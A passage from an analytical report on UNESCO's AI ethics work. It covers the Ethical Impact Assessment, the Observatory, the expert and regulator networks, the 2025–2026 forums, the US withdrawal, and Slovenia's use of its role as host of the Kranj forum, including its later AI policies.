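The Business Council for Ethics of AI is separate from the pledge. UNESCO says the council's tasks are to build technical skills in AI ethics, help design and carry out the EIA, and contribute to "intelligent regional regulations". Salesforce joined under an agreement made at the forum. UNESCO reported that the company promised to support the EIA, conduct impact assessments and promote the Recommendation to other businesses. Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, later announced that it had become the sixth member.

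Involving companies makes good practical sense because suppliers have to answer many of the EIA's questions. Engineers at Microsoft or Salesforce know what records a supplier keeps, such as error rates for different groups of users, and which questions nobody could answer. If UNESCO wrote the form without them, it might look strict but come back half empty. Companies may also be more willing to use a form they helped to write.

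But these companies sell software to the governments that are supposed to use the EIA, so they have an interest in easy questions, confidential results and no outside audits. The EIA doesn't require governments to publish results or accept outside audits. That suits the companies, but it doesn't prove that they weakened the EIA. UNESCO had no power to impose such requirements, and governments may well have wanted the same freedom. Outsiders cannot easily tell which parts of the procedure came from companies, and UNESCO could remove much of the suspicion by publishing the companies' proposals.

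Public bodies have also started to influence the EIA. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes pilots in Peru and Paraguay. Participants wanted plainer language, an interactive online version, environmental and social indicators, and a modular form that would let each institution concentrate on the relevant parts. The Paraguay pilot also revealed gaps between the EIA and the country's existing rules. The officials in the pilots have to use the EIA, so UNESCO should probably give their complaints more weight than suppliers' preferences. Apolitical notes that the published record does not detail what changed in the institutions afterwards.

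### The Observatory

UNESCO developed the Observatory with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported the Observatory. Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco were the first countries to share information about their readiness, according to the Queen Mary University of London article *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*. The website was also to carry research, analysis and examples of good practice.

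David Leslie, of Queen Mary and the Turing Institute, helped launch it at Kranj. He hoped it would amplify people left out of the international debate and make responsible practices, such as ethical impact assessment, visible. The choice of the first four countries fits the first aim, since none is in Europe or North America. Making the practices visible is harder because agencies can keep their assessments private.

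*Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (Werner, 2024) reported that the partners added new tools and resources in November 2024. The long-term plan is to host the results from every country that takes part in the RAM, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*. More countries have finished their reports since 2024, so the collection is larger than it was at the time of the Kranj forum.

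The Observatory publishes assessments that governments volunteered for and helped to write, rather than monitoring countries independently. A civil servant in a country that is just starting on AI policy could still learn a lot from Chile's report. It is unclear whether many civil servants use the site, as UNESCO does not seem to have published figures on its users.

### Experts Without Borders

UNESCO also launched the network of advisers at Kranj. Governments can ask for help carrying out the Recommendation, and UNESCO draws on an international pool of consultants, academics, officials and people from industry to provide it. The advisers mainly work with the Readiness Assessment Methodology and the Ethical Impact Assessment. ITU lists the project as open-ended and names more than 70 supporting member states, along with universities including Harvard, the Technical University of Munich and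 the University of Ghana.

The forum probably did not create this network. According to the ITU report, the network began in Kranj, but Media India Group's *UNESCO to support over 50 nations in designing Ethical AI Policy* dates its launch to June 2023, eight months earlier. UNESCO may have announced it in 2023 and formally opened it at the forum. The European Commission provided €4 million for a partnership that covered both the network and the Global Forum, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and EU are partnering to accelerate the implementation of Recommendations*.

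The network has since grown to include experts from more than 50 countries, who advise on policy and legislation and train officials, according to the University of Ottawa. Caitlin Corrigan of the Munich institute IEAI took part in the Bangkok forum as a member of the network. Published descriptions of the network cover its services more than its results, and UNESCO does not appear to have published a list of laws or procurement rules that governments changed on the experts' advice.

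UNESCO and its partners must also have prepared the Observatory well before February 2024. The forum gave them a deadline and an audience, but neither launch depended on what ministers and experts said there.

### Bangkok, June 2025

The third forum was about twice as large as the one in Kranj. More than 1,200 people from 88 countries attended 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*. They discussed education and health as well as newer subjects like neurotechnology and quantum computing. UNESCO launched two networks at the event.

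The Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities is for national regulators. Luxembourg's data protection authority reported attending a closed session on 24 June (CNPD, 2025). Existing members discussed their priorities there, and representatives of UNESCO's new initiative explained the benefits of joining. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure helped to develop the network, according to ASPBAE, an association for adult education in Asia and the Pacific. Huub Janssen spoke for the same Dutch authority at Kranj. There is no evidence that his speech led to the network, but the network is a sensible response to the problem he described.

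The network may also matter more to companies than the pledge does. Many regulators can demand documents or impose fines under their national laws, which UNESCO cannot do. If one regulator finds a fault in a product sold in thirty countries, the others would benefit from hearing about it quickly, but confidentiality rules may limit how much they can share. The sessions in Bangkok dealt mainly with how the network should operate.

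The second network is for civil society groups and universities, and is meant to help them exchange knowledge and campaign for a wider say in AI governance. Globethics, whose director had criticised the Kranj forum's emphasis on regulation, was a founding member (Globethics, 2025). Media Rights Agenda joined later, as it announced in *MRA Joins UNESCO’s Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics*. It also published several of the most detailed accounts of UNESCO's work on AI, which therefore cannot be assumed to be fully independent. Civil society groups did not get this network until 2025, although companies already had a comparable council, which helped design the EIA, before the Kranj forum.

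The Bangkok forum also produced an "outcome statement", but governments did not negotiate it. *From Dialogue to Action* (Sellick, 2025) reports that it came from two linked side events organised by the BRIDGES Coalition and Chulalongkorn University. According to Globethics, its recommendations include treating AI as a public good and protecting Indigenous peoples' control over their data.

### Riyadh, September 2026

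Saudi Arabia hosted the fourth forum from 14 to 17 September 2026, and this time there was an official text, though it is less clear how many governments support it. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), which carries a report from Senegal's press agency, describes a joint international declaration adopted at the end of the ministerial session. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) calls it a joint statement that Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) issued after a closed meeting. Abdullah Alghamdi, who co-chaired the meeting, is president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority and chairs ICAIRE's board, so he led the AI work of two of the three parties.

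More than 60 ministers and international representatives took part in the forum, but this does not show that they approved the text. No list of approving states appears to be public, so "joint statement" is the safer description until one is published.

Few governments would have had reason to object to the text. It calls for continued use of the Recommendation, more UNESCO support for national strategies, and attention to the needs of developing countries, especially in Africa. It also calls for narrower gaps in access to AI skills and infrastructure, which is close to the complaint Brazil's Renata Mielli had made at Kranj. The passages reported by allAfrica contain no deadline, budget or duty.

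At the opening, Alghamdi said countries should share principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures, Xinhua reported. Some adaptation is necessary, because Senegal and South Korea need different AI strategies. But a government can also cite its culture or priorities to justify ignoring a specific provision, such as the advice against mass surveillance.

### The United States leaves

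According to the U.S. State Department (2025), the United States will remain a full member of UNESCO until it withdraws on 31 December 2026. It gave notice in July 2025, about two years after rejoining. The department objected to UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes", its focus on the UN's development goals and its admission of Palestine as a member. AI was not among the reasons. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Azoulay called the decision disappointing but expected.

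*Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) points out that both Democratic and Republican administrations have opposed Palestine's admission to UNESCO since 2011. A later president could bring the United States back, as Joe Biden did, but UNESCO can hardly plan a long-term AI programme around American membership.

The United States' withdrawal from UNESCO has little legal effect on the Recommendation, which is voluntary. After December the country will have no vote in the General Conference and no member's duties to report to UNESCO. The political loss is greater because many of the leading AI developers are under American jurisdiction. The US government sent an envoy to Kranj, where other countries hoped to use UNESCO to influence how companies behave.

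UNESCO's new chief, Khaled el-Enany, wants the organisation to be "a true moderator in this global debate", according to Arab News' *UNESCO can be ‘moderator’ in AI debate* (2026). This is a realistic ambition for a body that cannot enforce its own texts. But a moderator needs the main parties to take part, and once the United States has left UNESCO, American officials could attend only as guests. American companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce can still advise UNESCO about the EIA, because nothing in the published terms of the pledge or the Business Council depends on their government's membership.

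## How did Slovenia use its role as host?

The forum gave the government of Slovenia, a country of about two million people, a rare chance to be noticed in AI policy. The government's national AI strategy, *NsUI 2030*, adopted two years later, cites the forum as evidence that the country can organise high-level events.

### Why Slovenia?

The Slovenian government's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* says the country was "not arbitrarily chosen", citing its long history of work on AI. The OECD survey *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* confirms this history, dating Slovenian AI research to the 1970s and listing centres at the Jožef Stefan Institute and at universities in Ljubljana, Maribor and Nova Gorica.

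Slovenia also had a direct link to UNESCO through the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which works under UNESCO's auspices at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. According to the OECD's *AI in Slovenia*, IRCAI's purpose is to bring AI expertise to UNESCO's programmes, especially for the UN's development goals.

The Slovenian government had also shown interest in the subject before the forum. Igor Papič, then education minister, attended the Prague forum in December 2022 and called for policymakers and the public to learn more about AI, as STA reported in *Minister Papič notes need for education on AI at global forum*. Slovenia was one of eight countries on the programme of the Prague forum's ministerial session, according to ActuIA. In November 2023, Ljubljana hosted a three-day Asia-Europe Foundation conference on education and AI, according to the government's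 *Slovenia hosted the 16th ASEF International Conference on Education* (2023).

It is much less clear how UNESCO chose Slovenia. Neither side appears to have published when or how the choice was made, or which other countries were candidates. Dariem wrote in *UNESCO to host global forum on artificial intelligence* that Azoulay and the Slovenian prime minister, Robert Golob, convened the meeting together, so their offices may simply have agreed on it. Several larger European countries also had decades of AI research. I can only guess, but a ministry's willingness to organise the event must have helped.

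Slovenia began a two-year term on the UN Security Council on 1 January 2024, five weeks before the forum, but no published account connects the two. President Nataša Pirc Musar addressed the Council on AI during the General Assembly session that opened in September 2025 and asked for regular briefings on AI developments that affect peace and security. She did not mention Kranj in that speech, *Statement by H.E. Ms. Nataša Pirc Musar*.

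### Meetings on the sidelines

Emilija Stojmenova Duh, the digital minister, held eight meetings during the forum, according to Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation. She met officials from six governments: Mayte Ledo of Spain, Alexandra van Huffelen of the Netherlands, Aisén Etcheverry of Chile, Laurence Ndong of Gabon, Abdullah Alghamdi of Saudi Arabia and Joshua Black of the US National Security Council. She also met Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Marija Pejčinović Burić of the Council of Europe.

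The ministry gives the names but doesn't say what anyone discussed. The Spanish government's *The Secretary of State for Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence participates* (2024) confirms Ledo's meeting but gives more space to her speech, which promoted Spain's role in getting the EU's AI regulation approved. Neither government mentions an agreement.

The meetings could still have been useful. In its later strategy, the government complained that Slovenia lacks permanent representatives in important international organisations and standards bodies. A minister from such a country would normally need several trips to see these eight people, but at Brdo she could see them in two days. Such contacts only help if somebody follows them up, though, and there is no public record of that.

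Pirc Musar met Pejčinović Burić, who had come to Slovenia for the forum, in Ljubljana on the first day. AI was a minor topic of their meeting. They discussed Gaza, Ukraine, the enforcement of human rights judgments and violence against women, and "also touched on" AI and data protection, according to the President of Slovenia's *President meets with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2024).

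Slovenians also ran parts of the programme. Aida Kamišalić Latifić, a state secretary at the digital ministry, moderated the ministers' session on regional approaches. The television journalist Igor Bergant moderated Monday morning and used the breaks between speakers to advertise the country, with a 60,000-year-old Neanderthal flute and what Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation calls a "5000-year-old bicycle". (This was presumably the ancient wheel from the marshes near Ljubljana, since the Slovenian word *kolo* means both.)

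Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO told the hosts that "everything was perfect in the organisation". It is harder to judge whether the event was good value, because the ministry's accounts give no budget and Slovenia's spending does not appear to be public. The European Commission helped fund the Global Forum, so Slovenia may not have paid for everything.

### What the hosts wanted others to accept

In her closing message, Stojmenova Duh said that AI models are a public good, that the world needs common standards and that countries should build on each other's work. All three positions suit a small state with little influence over global platforms and little money to build its own models.

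The claim that models already "belong to all of us" is the weak point, because companies own most of the leading ones and sell access to them. Some of those companies took part in a panel that same afternoon. Making models belong to everyone is a reasonable aim, but the ministry's summary does not explain how she expected to achieve it.

GOV.SI's account of Samo Zorc's remarks includes his call for more agile policymaking but nothing about what the national AI programme had achieved. The government adopted the programme in May 2021, six months before the Recommendation, with a budget of €110 million and six priority areas, including health, the public sector and language technology. According to the OECD, by November 2024 officials estimated total investment for 2021 to 2026 at about €113 million, including €65 million from the EU's recovery fund.

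So funding was roughly on plan, but the OECD also noted that the government was renewing the programme with more emphasis on measures it had not yet carried out. This only partly supports Zorc's case for agility, because a ministry can write policy quickly without carrying all of it out.

### From public good to sovereignty

The programme expired in 2025, and the government replaced it with NsUI 2030 at the start of 2026. The new strategy says that sovereignty, which was not in the foreground before, now matters in technology, infrastructure, data, regulation and language. It aims to make Slovenia less dependent on commercial providers, and it warns that if AI does not work well in Slovenian, the language will begin to disappear, and with it the nation and the state.

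This is closer to what Brazil's Renata Mielli and China's Zeng Yi had argued at Kranj than to what the hosts said there. The drafters cite generative AI, the global race for control of the technology and the EU's own plans for computing and data, all of which would have mattered without a forum, so the similarity does not show that the guests persuaded the hosts.

Some of the earlier message remains. The government plans a national AI service on Slovenian computers, under the principle of "AI in the public interest". Companies, public bodies, researchers and charities could use it to run domestic, European and adapted frontier models cheaply. This makes the idea of AI as a public good more concrete, though mainly for users in Slovenia. The drafters also argue that international cooperation strengthens sovereignty because it lets a small country help write the rules.

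In May 2026, President Pirc Musar held a discussion on AI at Brdo. Its conclusions, which she published as *Zaključki in priporočila 6. predsedničinega foruma* (2026), warned that funding for the Slovenian language model GaMS might end that July, despite its high ranking among European models.

The same document calls it surprising that no Slovenian expert sat on either the UN's high-level advisory body on AI or its independent scientific panel. It suggests that Slovenia consider leading the creation of a permanent global AI organisation. NsUI 2030 lists similar problems, including too few Slovenians at international AI events and poor coordination between ministries. If hosting the forum raised the country's profile, it had not raised it enough to fix these problems.

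Slovenians have had more success in the EU. Stojmenova Duh, who has returned to academic work, joined the scientific panel that advises the European Commission on the AI Act, as the University of Ljubljana announced in *Assoc. Prof. Dr Emilija Stojmenova Duh appointed to the EU AI Act* (2026).

### Carrying out the Recommendation at home

The digital ministry said Slovenia was taking part in UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, but no Slovenian report appears to have come out by late 2026. This is awkward because Slovenia, as host, spent the first morning of the forum asking other countries how ready they were. The assessment may be unfinished, or the government may have decided that its own reviews and the OECD's were enough.

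In the month of the forum, UNESCO (2024) and its national commissions in Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia gave Slovenian readers a brochure about the Recommendation. It describes the Recommendation as an internationally agreed legal document which ensures that every organisation, company or individual developing or deploying AI does so ethically and in line with human rights. The Recommendation is voluntary, so it cannot ensure this, and someone who relied on the brochure could easily think they had an enforceable right.

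IRCAI had a clearer role in the 2025 forum in Bangkok, for which it and UNESCO organised the call for research papers. Researchers submitted abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words, and the organisers chose 36 for presentation and named 12 of them the best, according to IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* (2025). One first prize went to a study of AI literacy training at the Women's University in Africa. An honourable mention went to a proposal to turn UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment into a way of learning from admirable people in technology, rather than just complying with rules. In January, IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026) announced that UNESCO had released the 36 abstracts as proceedings.

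One of the third-prize papers, on Brazil's AI observatory, had seven authors, including a senior IRCAI researcher. IRCAI gave his affiliation in its announcement but didn't name the judges or explain how they handled the conflict of interest. An outside jury would have made the award more credible, though the paper may well have deserved it.

This work gave researchers a place in the forum series and kept Slovenia involved after the Kranj forum ended. Slovenia's hosting may have helped IRCAI get the work, but IRCAI was already UNESCO's partner on AI and would have been a natural choice anyway.

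### The EU's law and the ethics council

Ethics remained part of Slovenia's message after Stojmenova Duh left office. Her successor, Ksenija Klampfer, promoted ethical AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (CE Report, *Slovenia pushes for ethical AI at Paris summit*, 2025). The foreign and digital ministries also continued their national AI conferences, but had started them before the forum. In June 2024, President Nataša Pirc Musar praised the ministries for organising one for the second year running (*Govor predsednice Republike Slovenije Nataše Pirc Musar na drugi nacionalni konferenci*, 2024).

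By the fourth conference, in June 2025, the defence ministry had joined the organisers and the EU's AI Act had become a main subject. Klampfer said that Slovenia was actively implementing the Act, according to the Slovenian government's *Fourth national conference on artificial intelligence*. One would expect this focus, because a ministry with limited staff will give priority to a law with deadlines and fines over a recommendation that has neither.

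On 3 February 2026, almost exactly two years after the forum, Slovenia's Ministry of Digital Transformation invited experts to apply for the five seats on the National Council for Ethics in AI. Members serve for five years and must between them cover law, ethics, technical subjects and social science, according to the ministry's *Javni poziv za kandidiranje strokovnjakov/-inj s področja umetne inteligence* (2026). The ministry proposes the members and the government appoints them.

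The ministry's legal basis for the council was Slovenia's law for implementing the AI Act, and its call mentions neither UNESCO nor the forum. But the AI Act only requires member states to designate supervisory authorities, so Slovenia chose to add an ethics council. The Recommendation suggests that states consider a national ethics commission, and of all the Slovenian policies after 2024, the council is probably the one it is most likely to have had some influence on, perhaps through officials who had worked on the forum. Showing that influence would require the drafting papers for the law.

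### A new government

The president's conclusions warned in May 2026 that Slovenian governments too often forget their predecessors' strategies. By November Janez Janša was prime minister again, and a new Strategic Council for AI and digitalisation held its first session at Brdo. The council has little in common with the forum apart from the venue. Primorske novice's *Janša* (2026) reported that Janša's previous government had a similar council, also chaired by Mark Boris Andrijanič. The change of government therefore adequately explains the new one.

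The council has 48 members in six working groups, on digital government, digital health, schools, cybersecurity, AI in business, and a competitive business environment. No group is specifically about ethics, though Janša said the council would also prepare the ground for regulation. Andrijanič wants citizens to be able to deal with the state through a phone app, and promised a first package of measures by early March 2027. Janša aims for Slovenia to be among the five most digitally developed countries by about 2031, though he did not say which countries he was comparing it with. He asked members for solutions that already work elsewhere, much as Stojmenova Duh had advised at Kranj.

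The Strategic Council will also prepare changes to the digital strategy that the previous government adopted. The ethics council should be harder to drop because it was created by law, but the government does not appear to have named any of the council's five members yet.
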